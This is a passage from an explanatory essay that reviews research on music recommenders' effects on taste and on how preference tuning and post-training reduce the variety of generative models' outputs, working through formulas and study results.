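Openness rose slightly by the end of the sessions. A randomly chosen score from after the sessions would be higher than one from before in about 54% of cases, where 50% means no change. A month later the figure was 52%, and the difference from the start was no longer statistically significant. Porcaro and colleagues infer that the effect decays rapidly once recommendations stop. But 54% and 52% are so close that the study provides little evidence of either a gain or a decline.

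Hearing more genres made no detectable difference to openness. At the end, the groups differed by an estimated 0.09 points on the scale from 0 to 5, with a standard error of 0.26, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of half a point in either direction.

Variety had clearer effects on curiosity and knowledge. After a typical session, 15 people in the diverse group opened a playlist of the full tracks, compared with 9 in the trance group. The diverse group still seems to have liked the mixes slightly less. Before the sessions, 79% of the diverse group disagreed that electronic music mostly has acoustic instruments. Afterward about half did, while opinion in the trance group hardly changed.

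Everyone in the study heard electronic music, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The small rise in openness could have come from answering the same questions several times, or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. Taste also had little chance to change, because the median participant began with an openness score of 4 out of 5 and the 20 mixes add up to just one hour of music.

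People's own accounts suggest a larger change. At the end of the study, they rated their appreciation of electronic music 3.67 out of 5 on average, and remembered it as 3.07 before the study. But they gave both ratings in the same survey and may have misremembered their earlier opinion. Reusch, Bomnüter and Ellersdorfer (2026) also relied on self-reports, in a survey of 129 people aged 25 to 34. Those who valued a recommender more reported that their musical taste had expanded more, but the survey can't show that the recommender expanded it.

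Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, examined listening as well as opinions. Over six weeks, participants used a tool to explore one of 13 genres. To encourage them to choose something unfamiliar, the researchers put the genres furthest from their usual listening at the top of the list. Classical was the most popular choice. The tool then ranked tracks within the chosen genre by

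$$\text{score} = w \times \text{match to the listener} + (1-w) \times \text{match to the genre}$$

The researchers randomly assigned people a first playlist with $w$ set at either 0.8, which made it more personalized, or 0.2, which made it more typical of the genre. In three later sessions, people set $w$ themselves with a slider.

At the second session, people who had started with the more typical playlist set the slider $w$ lower by 0.08, but there was no clear difference after that. Interest fell over time, with 86% of people playing their first playlist more than once, compared with 55% for the third. Of the 338 people who completed at least two sessions, 251 completed all four. The researchers had left out several people who spent very little time with the tool, so those who remained were probably keener than average.

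By the final session, people's most-played Spotify tracks had moved slightly closer to the genre they had chosen. Liang and Willemsen measured distance by energy, mood, danceability and acousticness, and found that it fell by an average of 0.034, on a scale where people's distances ranged from about 0 to 1. The fall was larger among people who had started with the more typical playlist. That difference is better evidence than the average fall, because the researchers had assigned the playlists at random.

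Still, the study may have changed only what people played, not what they like. The researchers asked people to listen to the playlists, and those plays could themselves change which tracks a person played most. Daily Spotify users shifted less, which would make sense if the playlists were a smaller part of their listening. Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that they can't tell whether the tool or something else caused the change. They also took their last measurement at the start of the final session, so they couldn't see what people played after the study ended.

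In a study of 1,064 people, Alves nudged users of a book recommendation app towards genres they didn't usually prefer. Users added more books from these genres to their reading lists, but the nudges could also make recommendations seem less relevant, which lowered users' satisfaction and their intention to use the app again.

### Accurate predictions and bored listeners

If liking follows an inverted U, a service that judges music by short-term reactions can misjudge both new and overplayed songs. "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste", published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, presents a formal model of this problem. Knight, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, describes the model in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* and argues that engagement reflects both how good the music is and how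 familiar the listener already is with its style.

A simplified formula, which isn't Knight's own, illustrates the problem. Suppose a listener's enjoyment $E$ of a genre depends on its quality $q$ and the listener's familiarity $f$ with it, on a scale from 0 to 10:

$$E = q - \frac{(f-5)^2}{5}$$

Knight imagines a recommender choosing music in 1978, when hip-hop was new. Say disco has a quality of 6 and a familiarity of 5, hip-hop has a quality of 8 and a familiarity of 0, and each month of recommending a genre adds 1 to the listener's familiarity with it.

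| Months of recommending the genre | Enjoyment of disco | Enjoyment of hip-hop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 7.8 |

A service that tests disco and hip-hop for one month will choose disco, even though hip-hop would be ahead after two months. Knight calls this myopia. Tests that are too short can cause it even when a service accounts for how familiarity works. Knight writes that platforms usually run tests for weeks or months, while people's appreciation of a genre develops over years.

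A service can also go wrong by treating engagement as a fixed measure of quality. In the example, it would value hip-hop at 4.8 and stop recommending it. When the listener tires of disco, the service could switch to funk, also familiar, and return to disco after a rest. All its predictions would be correct, including how quickly the listener gets bored, but it would never learn how much the listener could have enjoyed hip-hop. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Knight finds that larger catalogues make the problem worse, because the service can keep rotating familiar music while good unfamiliar music stays undiscovered.

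Less accurate predictions can therefore leave listeners better off. If the service mistakenly kept recommending hip-hop for a second month, the listener's enjoyment would reach 6.2, compared with 5.2 after two months of disco. In Knight's model, moderate error improves listeners' long-run welfare, but too much reduces it because recommendations become less informed. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, points out that this result depends on the model's assumptions, and that a service could add variety deliberately rather than by mistake.

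Knight's model is theoretical and doesn't use data on real subscribers. It assumes an inverted U, in which people grow to like music as they hear it repeatedly and then tire of it. The evidence for this pattern is mixed, and the model's practical importance depends on how quickly both changes happen. Knight notes that radio stations and other gatekeepers resisted hip-hop for years, so the genre's history doesn't show that human curators would do better. Knight also suggests that audiences' fatigue with Marvel films illustrates the problem, but lower quality or changes in cinema-going could also have reduced the films' takings.

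Researchers could test the model's prediction that services optimizing for short-term engagement offer a narrower selection, and bore people sooner, than human editors do. Even if the prediction proved true, people's tastes wouldn't necessarily become more alike, since a service could keep each listener on a different genre.

### How long the effects have lasted

Psychology research offers good evidence that repeated exposure makes people like things more, at least until they get bored. The evidence that a streaming service's recommendations have a lasting effect on taste is weak. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) calls recent evidence on whether recommenders reinforce people's preferences "mixed and inconclusive".

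Part of the reason is that researchers have rarely followed people for long. The anchoring experiments measured reactions within minutes, and the Music Lab within a single visit. Porcaro and colleagues followed people for only a month after the recommendations stopped, and the effects of Spotify's podcast experiment shrank within weeks. Anderson and colleagues found that the variety of people's listening was fairly stable over a year, but they measured what people played, not what they liked. Salvador reports that Spotify's researchers have tested ways to predict whether a listener will stay with a new podcast over two months, far less than the years Knight has in mind.

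These studies therefore can't rule out a slow change in taste. To detect one, researchers would need to assign people to different recommenders for a year or more, withdraw the recommendations, and ask everyone some months later to rate the same songs without seeing any ratings from the service or other listeners.

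## How tuning on pooled preferences could narrow a generative model

A generative model assigns a probability to each possible response to a request, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two people who ask for a short story about a doctor can therefore get different stories. Preference tuning changes the probabilities to favour outputs that human raters liked. The mathematics of this tuning implies that, at the settings developers commonly use, an output preferred by a modest majority of raters will almost completely displace the alternatives. This is a form of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few outputs when many would be acceptable.

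### From a 60% majority to 98% of outputs

Developers usually turn raters' choices between two outputs, A and B, into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the Elo ratings used in chess. It gives each output a reward $r$ and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

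If a share $p$ of raters prefer A, the rewards fit the data when

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An even split gives a gap of 0, a 60/40 split gives $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41, and an 80/20 split gives 1.39.

When developers then tune the generative model on these rewards, they add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to produce the highest-scoring output every time. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of output $y$ before tuning and $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards, the training maximizes

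$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two models are identical and grows as they move apart. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another gains nothing, so $r(y) - \beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every output. Rearranging this gives

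$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

For two outputs, substituting the reward gap gives the odds of A against B:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this two-outcome result. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the starting model produces A and B equally often. With $\beta$ at 1, the tuned model has the same odds as the raters and produces A 60% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, its odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and it produces A about 98% of the time.

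According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the tuned model produces A, again assuming equal starting odds.

| Raters who prefer A | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

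The result also holds for direct preference optimization, a popular method that learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two outputs, provided that one set of rewards can describe all the raters' choices. In one of their examples, 55% of people favour one way to reduce income inequality, and 20%, 15% and 10% favour three others. If the model is equally likely to give each answer before tuning and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula implies that the tuned model will give the leading answer more than 99.99% of the time.

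People who make the same request therefore become much more likely to get the same output. The chance that two of them do is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the model's outputs. In the 60/40 case, it rises from 0.52 when $\beta$ is 1 to 0.97 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

### What the formula assumes

The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The figures above assume rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale, so they apply to a real model only if its developers don't rescale the rewards.

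The result also depends on the starting model. If it produces A only 10% of the time, a 60/40 split with $\beta$ at 0.1 raises A to 87% instead of 98%. If raters are evenly split, tuning leaves the starting odds unchanged, so an output that begins at 5% against a rival's 95% stays at 5%. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a weak penalty and equal rewards as two common settings in which the training target is itself concentrated on few outputs. A more accurate training algorithm wouldn't solve the problem, because it would reach the same narrow target.

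*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this with a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but the two papers use "collapse" differently. The proof shows that any output the starting model could produce keeps some probability after tuning. In the 80/20 case, that probability is about one in a million for the less popular output, so a user who makes a request once or twice would not notice that it still exists.

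Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that updates along the way can favour outputs that are already common. Each output's update depends on its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose there are two good outputs with a reward of 1 and probabilities of 40% and 30%, and a bad one with a reward of 0 and a probability of 30%. The average reward is 0.7, so the good outputs get updates of 0.12 and 0.09, and the gap between them widens even though they are equally good.

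Their equation describes training on reward alone. The penalty works against this drift, although Sinha and colleagues argue that developers must set it carefully. The drift in this example also slows as the bad output disappears, because the average reward rises towards 1.

Another assumption is about why raters disagree. If 60% choose A because they like it more and 40% like B more, a model that almost always produces A fails to reflect a real difference in taste. If everyone would choose A on reflection, the same model corrects the mistakes of the 40% who chose B. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in a widely used set of comparisons, and that much of this disagreement is probably random noise. Some sharpening toward the majority answer may therefore be useful for factual questions, but it is harder to defend when the choice is between two styles of music.

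A long output also has far more than two possible versions. Countless stories about a doctor could earn nearly the same reward, so the formula allows people to get different texts. But it predicts that any feature raters tend to reward, such as a hopeful ending, will become much more common across all the stories.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias, report finding it in preference datasets, and explain it using well-established findings in cognitive psychology. The mere-exposure effect would produce such a bias.

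A model trained on existing text gives conventional sentences a higher probability than strange ones, so its probabilities are a rough measure of how typical a sentence is. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes Zhang and colleagues as finding that raters favour the response the starting model was more likely to produce, even when both responses are equally correct. The likelier response might also be clearer or better organized, and comparing only equally correct responses doesn't rule this out.

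Typicality bias is especially effective at reducing variety because it makes already likely outputs more likely. Suppose a model chooses between two equally good opening lines and produces the more conventional one 60% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer that line because it sounds familiar. Tuning with $\beta$ at 0.1 multiplies the starting odds of 1.5 by $(55/45)^{10}$, or about 7.4. The resulting odds of about 11 to 1 mean that the conventional line appears 92% of the time. If raters had judged the lines equal, it would have stayed at 60%.

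Collecting more comparisons would not fix this, because a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would also learn their liking for the familiar. In a recommender, by contrast, more data on obscure songs can reduce popularity bias.

### How one score represents people who disagree

Raters' choices depend on things that are not in the reward model's data, such as their income, age and mood. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that when hidden context affects the comparisons, the reward model ranks outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of outputs compared equally often.

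An output's Borda count is how often people prefer it to another output, averaged over all the outputs it could be compared with. In an election, a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks them above a rival. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a favourite colour.

| | First | Second | Third |
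|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Red | Green | Blue |
| Three people | Blue | Red | Green |

Red gets two points from each of the first two people and one point from each of the other three, for a total of 7. Blue gets two points from each of those three, for a total of 6, and green gets 2. Red therefore has the highest reward, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours.

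Adding green to the comparisons changes which colour the tuned model favours, even though green is nobody's favourite. If the raters compared only red and blue, this would be the 60/40 case, and a model tuned with $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting odds would produce blue 98% of the time. If they compare all three colours equally often, the best-fitting reward for red is 0.31 higher than for blue, and the tuned model produces red about 95% of the time, although the raters' preferences between red and blue are the same. Which preference becomes the default can therefore depend on which other options developers included in the comparisons.

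Maura-Rivero and colleagues see this as a failure to respect the majority. But red is also a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. The voting rule determines which output scores highest, and the smaller $\beta$ is, the more completely that output displaces the others. Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume the penalty is negligible, and note that a stronger one would keep the model closer to its starting point, which nobody chose to match people's preferences.

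Comparisons also leave out how much people care about each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and learns from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the advice for the majority but leaves some poorer students unaware of aid they need.

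*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from an option and the other 30% lose a larger amount. If the loss is 10 units, the average effect is a loss of 2.3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with a slight preference choose inconsistently, so the 70% pick the option in about 73% of comparisons, while the 30% almost never do. The option still wins 51% of comparisons overall, so the reward model prefers it. In a simple class of models, Aouad and colleagues show that standard reward learning gives people less weight the more certain they are of their choices.

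Pooling doesn't always distort preferences in this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks outputs by their average benefit if the differences between raters follow the same random pattern for every output. They also point out that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if the people who hold them have extreme views.

All these results concern requests that omit the relevant facts. If a student mentions having a low income, or a listener asks for a funk song, the reward model can use that information, and the tuned model has a separate set of probabilities for responses to that request. The variety that remains across an audience therefore depends partly on how much people tell the model.

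### Why people accept the default

In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) modeled how people weigh the effort of explaining what they want against the benefit of getting it. Each user has a preferred output, represented by a number $\theta$, which could stand for the length of a summary or the political leaning of a news article. Preferences follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$. The AI has information about this distribution, but not about where any one user falls within it.

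The user sends a message $s$, which conveys $\theta$ imprecisely, and the AI produces a weighted average of the message and the population mean:

$$\text{output} = \kappa s + (1-\kappa)\mu$$

The weight $\kappa$ is close to 1 when the message is precise. It is 0 when the message has no information about the user's preference, and the user then gets the default, $\mu$. Users choose the level of precision that minimizes the squared difference between the output and their preference, plus a cost $\lambda$ for each unit of information in the message. They can also do the task themselves at a fixed cost and get exactly what they want.

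People with common preferences accept the default, people with less common preferences explain what they want, and people with the most unusual preferences work without the AI. The table applies the formulas of Castro and colleagues to a case where preferences have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, $\lambda$ is 1, and everyone uses the AI.

| User's preference | Average output | Average squared error |
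|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 0.32 |

In this case, the 61% of users within 0.87 standard deviations of the mean accept the default, and the variance of what people produce is only about half the variance of what they want. Outputs change most for people whose preferences are just common enough that explaining them isn't worth the effort.

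Castro and colleagues assume an ideal AI, which knows the full range of preferences and makes the best use of each message, to show that outputs can converge even without any fault in the AI. The mechanism is therefore separate from the sharpening described above, and a real model could have both. If tuning moves the default away from the population's average, the effect can go largely unnoticed. In the model, a small shift leaves users almost as well off overall, because about half of them benefit and the rest lose by similar amounts. It still changes what people produce, so the tastes of a small group of raters could influence a much larger population.

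Castro and colleagues also considered what happens if each new version of the AI learns people's preferences from outputs made with the previous version. The range of outputs narrows, which makes unusual preferences harder to communicate, and more people accept the default. If everyone uses the AI and there is a limit to how unusual preferences can be, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. Without such a limit, they never become identical, though their variety may still shrink towards zero.

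This resembles the feedback loop in a recommender, but the extreme result depends on everyone using the AI. When people can work without it, those with the most unusual preferences eventually do, and their work restores some variety to the training data. In the simulations, outputs also formed a few clusters away from the mean, so an audience could split into several standard types instead of converging on one.

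The model assumes that users know what they want, know what the AI will produce and never change their taste. It also reduces preferences to a single scale, although an image or a song has many features that a user might leave unspecified.

### How a model fills in what people leave out

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study requests that leave many features unspecified. Someone who asks for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree hasn't said what kind of tree or what colour the robot should be, so the model has to guess. Guessing saves the user time, but it can make outputs alike in every respect that people don't specify.

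In the model, each output has $n$ features that come in two versions, and each user prefers one version of every feature. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite typical preferences, but each user has a fixed probability of departing from the group's preference on any feature. The AI is given these patterns and can ask the user questions before producing an output. The user's benefit is $n$ minus the number of questions and the number of wrong guesses.

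Suppose there are ten features, 90% of users belong to the majority group, and people depart from their group's preference on 10% of features. If the AI asks nothing, it should give everyone the majority's version of all ten features. Majority users then get one wrong feature on average and minority users get nine, for an overall average of 1.8. Asking one question would lower the overall average only to about 1.6 and would take 1 unit of benefit from every user. An AI that maximizes the average benefit therefore asks nothing, which leaves minority users with nine wrong features on average.

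The best number of questions for the AI to ask rises if it gives more weight to the people it serves worst. Park and colleagues tested this with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked. When they treated a question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess, asking four questions gave the highest average benefit. As they gave more weight to the people who were worst off, the best number rose to nine and then ten. These numbers depend on how much people dislike answering questions, which they assumed was the same for everyone.

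However, more concern for fairness doesn't always produce more varied outputs. In the theoretical model, placing very heavy weight on the worst-off users can lead the AI to ask fewer questions again, which leaves it with less information for tailoring its outputs to each user.

### Competition between producers

People who use generative models to make things for an audience may have a reason to avoid a model's default output. Raghavan (2024) models this in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* with the word game Scattergories, in which players score only for valid answers that nobody else gives. If the category is fish beginning with S, a player might do better with "snapper" than "salmon" because others are more likely to think of salmon.

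In the simplest version of the model for a market, two producers each make one of two kinds of content. The first kind is worth 3 and the second is worth 2, and producers who make the same kind share its value. A producer with no competitor would always make the first kind. With a competitor who makes it with probability $q$, the expected earnings from the two kinds are

$$3\left(1-\frac{q}{2}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad 2\left(1-\frac{1-q}{2}\right)$$

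These are equal when $q$ is 4/5, so in equilibrium each producer makes the first kind 80% of the time and the second kind 20% of the time. Competition creates some variety, but less than would be best overall. Consumers would get the most total value from a 60/40 split, because producers would duplicate each other less often.

Raghavan proves both results more generally. Variety increases with more competitors or a larger penalty for making the same thing, but the equilibrium is never more varied than the social optimum. Producers can also gain by switching to a different AI model, even one that is worse on average, if it produces things that others don't. This might give developers a reason to build models that differ from one another.

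The result depends on how far a user can steer a model. Raghavan assumes that users can make any output more or less likely but can't change the order in which the model ranks outputs. Under this assumption, if the model ranks "salmon" above "snapper", no prompt can reverse that order. In practice, detailed prompts can, as Raghavan acknowledges, so users may be able to get more variety from one model than the theory allows.

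Competition also helps only when producers lose something by being similar. A novelist loses sales if a hundred others publish the same plot, but a person writing a birthday message loses nothing if strangers send the same one. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems and have little reason to vary them until other teachers post solutions online. Some markets may even reward similarity. If a recommender favours certain features, as music executives believe Spotify's does, producers have an incentive to include them.

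### How tuned models differ from recommenders

A recommender, unlike a standard tuned model, scores items separately for each person. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A and 40 prefer B. The table uses the earlier formula, with equal starting odds, to compare a recommender given each person's preference with a tuned model given no information about them.

| System | People who get A | People who get B | People who get what they prefer |
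|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Tuned model, $\beta = 1$ | 60 | 40 | 52 |
| Tuned model, $\beta = 0.1$ | 98 | 2 | 60 |

The recommender and the first tuned model produce the same collective diversity, but the tuned model gives A and B to people at random, so only about half get what they prefer. The sharper model reduces variety and satisfies more people. A system that knows nothing about its individual users and gives each of them a single output can do no better than favour the majority's choice. A larger $\beta$ would preserve variety, but the model would need information about individual users to match that variety to their tastes.

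No real recommender has data on everybody's preferences. A new user has no history, and Netflix's system appears to rely more on general popularity when it has little data. A generative model with no information about a user starts every conversation in a similar position, but the user can tell it what they want, while a recommender mostly has to infer it.

The two systems also affect different kinds of variety. A recommender chooses from a catalogue that other people made, so it can direct attention towards a few songs, but the rest remain available through search. Any effect on the songs themselves depends on how artists and labels respond. A generative model makes the work, so a narrow default directly reduces the variety of new works if many people publish what it gives them. But a user can also ask it for something that no catalogue contains, such as a funk arrangement of a Gregorian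 chant. The penalty preserves some probability for any output the starting model could produce, and a specific request can make an otherwise rare output likely.

The two systems are becoming more alike. Park and colleagues note that chatbot providers have begun to save information about users to personalize responses. A model that remembers each person's preferences would no longer give everyone the same default, so people's outputs should become less alike. It could also behave like Spotify's personalized podcast recommendations, which made listeners differ more from one another while each listener appeared to hear a narrower range of podcasts.

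## How varied the output of generative models is

Researchers test whether models are as narrow as the theory of preference tuning predicts by sending a model the same request many times and comparing the responses. The results depend heavily on how they define similarity and what they compare the responses with. A model that gives everyone similar responses by default may still be able to produce something different on request, so researchers have to test that ability separately.

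### Whether different models give the same answers

The widely cited *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, taken from a collection of 26,070 that people had sent to GPT-4. The main results cover 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times at settings that allow a good deal of randomness.

An embedding model then turned each response into a vector, much as Spotify's map does with songs, and the cosine between two vectors measured how similar the two responses were. Identical responses score 1. When a single model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Pairs drawn at random from all the responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

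Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced identical mottos when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time and reported that the 1,250 responses formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

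If different models produce similar output, having many of them on the market adds less variety than one might expect. Raghavan's idea that producers could stand out by switching to another model would also work less well.

Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate each of 750 responses, and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less closely when people rated the responses about equally or disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to responses that people consider equally good, so tuning would favour one of them for no good reason. But looking only at responses with similar ratings lowers the correlation by itself, because small random differences then make up more of the variation, so the drop is weak evidence of a particular fault in reward models.

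### A stricter comparison

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes both the baseline and the example about time. The researchers asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors about time and eleven other topics. Another language model then identified what each of the 750 responses about time compared time to.

A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, some of which offered several metaphors. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In data from 43 of the original models, a river appeared in 90.2% of responses and weaving in 3.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the responses have one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters.

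This correction doesn't make the models' output look more varied. Among the new responses that gave only one metaphor for time, 85.1% compared it to a river, so there is about a 72% chance that two drawn at random would both do so. If the responses were split evenly between two metaphors, the chance of a match would be 50%. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics. On average, each topic's most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify.

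The dispute over the baseline matters more for the general claim. Two responses to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be more alike than responses to unrelated requests, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was between 0.70 and 0.72. The table shows how often each kind of pair exceeded 0.8. The ranges reflect two ways of deciding whether ideas differ.

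| Pairs of responses | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| To the same request, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 61% |

The last figure comes from Jiang and colleagues' test of a sampling method meant to increase variety. It is still two to three times the figure for different ideas, so some of the original effect remains. The comparison is rough because the original chart appears to be based on each request's average similarity, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues count individual pairs.

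The stricter baseline weakens the evidence that different models converge. At the lower end of the reported range, two models' responses had an average similarity of 0.71, about the same as for two different ideas. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number of models would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote a response, and 1 if every model's responses were distinct. Eight is closer to the figure for distinct models, but nobody knows what the number would be if 25 people wrote the responses.

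Neither paper compares the models with people. A group of people would repeat some ideas too, and people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three requests through crowdsourcing, but suspected that language models had written most of them. The researchers conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish whether the Artificial Hivemind is real.

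### Which stage of training reduces variety

Developers first train a base model to continue existing text, then make it useful as an assistant through several further stages called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference tuning usually follows, and many developers add reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers on problems where a program can check the answer.

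The idea that preference tuning reduces variety predates these studies. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that models tuned with human feedback produced less varied outputs than models with only supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the loss of variety through each stage. They used Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers published copies from every stage of training. Each copy gave 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, computer code and stories. They again used embeddings to measure variety, taking the average distance between responses to the same prompt.

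The table shows the changes in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%. The Think model learns to reason at length before it answers, and the Instruct model answers directly.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Most of the loss therefore came before preference tuning. Six other versions, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept an average of 93% of the base model's variety.

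Karouzos and colleagues attribute much of the difference between Think and Instruct to their training examples. Two other language models wrote the examples for Think. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's variety. Training on examples from a wider range of sources raised this to 62%, and preference tuning then cut it to 39%. The examples for the two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

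Preference tuning may also have had an indirect effect. The models that wrote the examples, including versions of GPT-4, had themselves been post-trained. If preference tuning had narrowed their responses, Olmo would have learned the narrower range by imitation, and that loss would appear in the table under supervised fine-tuning.

The results for stories bear most directly on culture. Among 16 stories written from the same prompt, the effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 with the base model to about 2.6 with the post-trained models, even though the vocabulary became more varied. A language model acting as judge rated the post-trained models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time. That judge had also been post-trained, so it may be biased toward similar stories.

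Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among only the correct answers for six tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained. On mathematics problems, 57% to 64% remained, and on one of the two coding tests, less than 10% did. Stories can't be checked for correctness, so some of the base model's extra variety may have come from stories that few people would want to read.

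### Which ideas disappear

Average similarity doesn't show which ideas a model has stopped mentioning. To find these, *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared how base and post-trained models from eight families answered 64 versions of a question about the best way to address climate change. Each model answered every version 50 times. A language model picked out key terms from the answers, and the researchers sorted the terms into 48 topics.

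After post-training, models mentioned renewable energy far more often, and mentioned social and political change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power less often. Peter and colleagues write that large post-trained models were almost 50 times more likely than small base models to mention renewable energy. This figure is a ratio of odds, so it overstates the change in probability. If a small base model mentioned renewable energy in 20% of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives about 11 to 1, so the large post-trained model would mention it in about 92% of answers, or 4.6 times as often. The comparison also combines the effects of size and post-training.

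The wording of the questions probably contributed too. Many asked for the best or most promising solution in a single sentence, so a model had to leave most ideas out. A person who thought renewable energy was the best solution would also give that answer every time. Post-trained models tended to write more concisely, so they would mention fewer secondary ideas even if they could still discuss them.

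Peter and colleagues see a bias towards technical solutions over social ones. Their second test, on poverty and homelessness, only partly supports this. Post-training reduced mentions of rental and pension reforms, but greatly increased mentions of universal basic income, which is itself a large economic reform. Four newer models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano, mentioned nuclear power much more often than the older post-trained models. So the favoured ideas vary by subject and model generation.

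A similar effect could occur when people ask a model for film plots or song lyrics. Each response might be good, but some themes might almost never appear unless people ask for them.

### A narrow default or a lost ability

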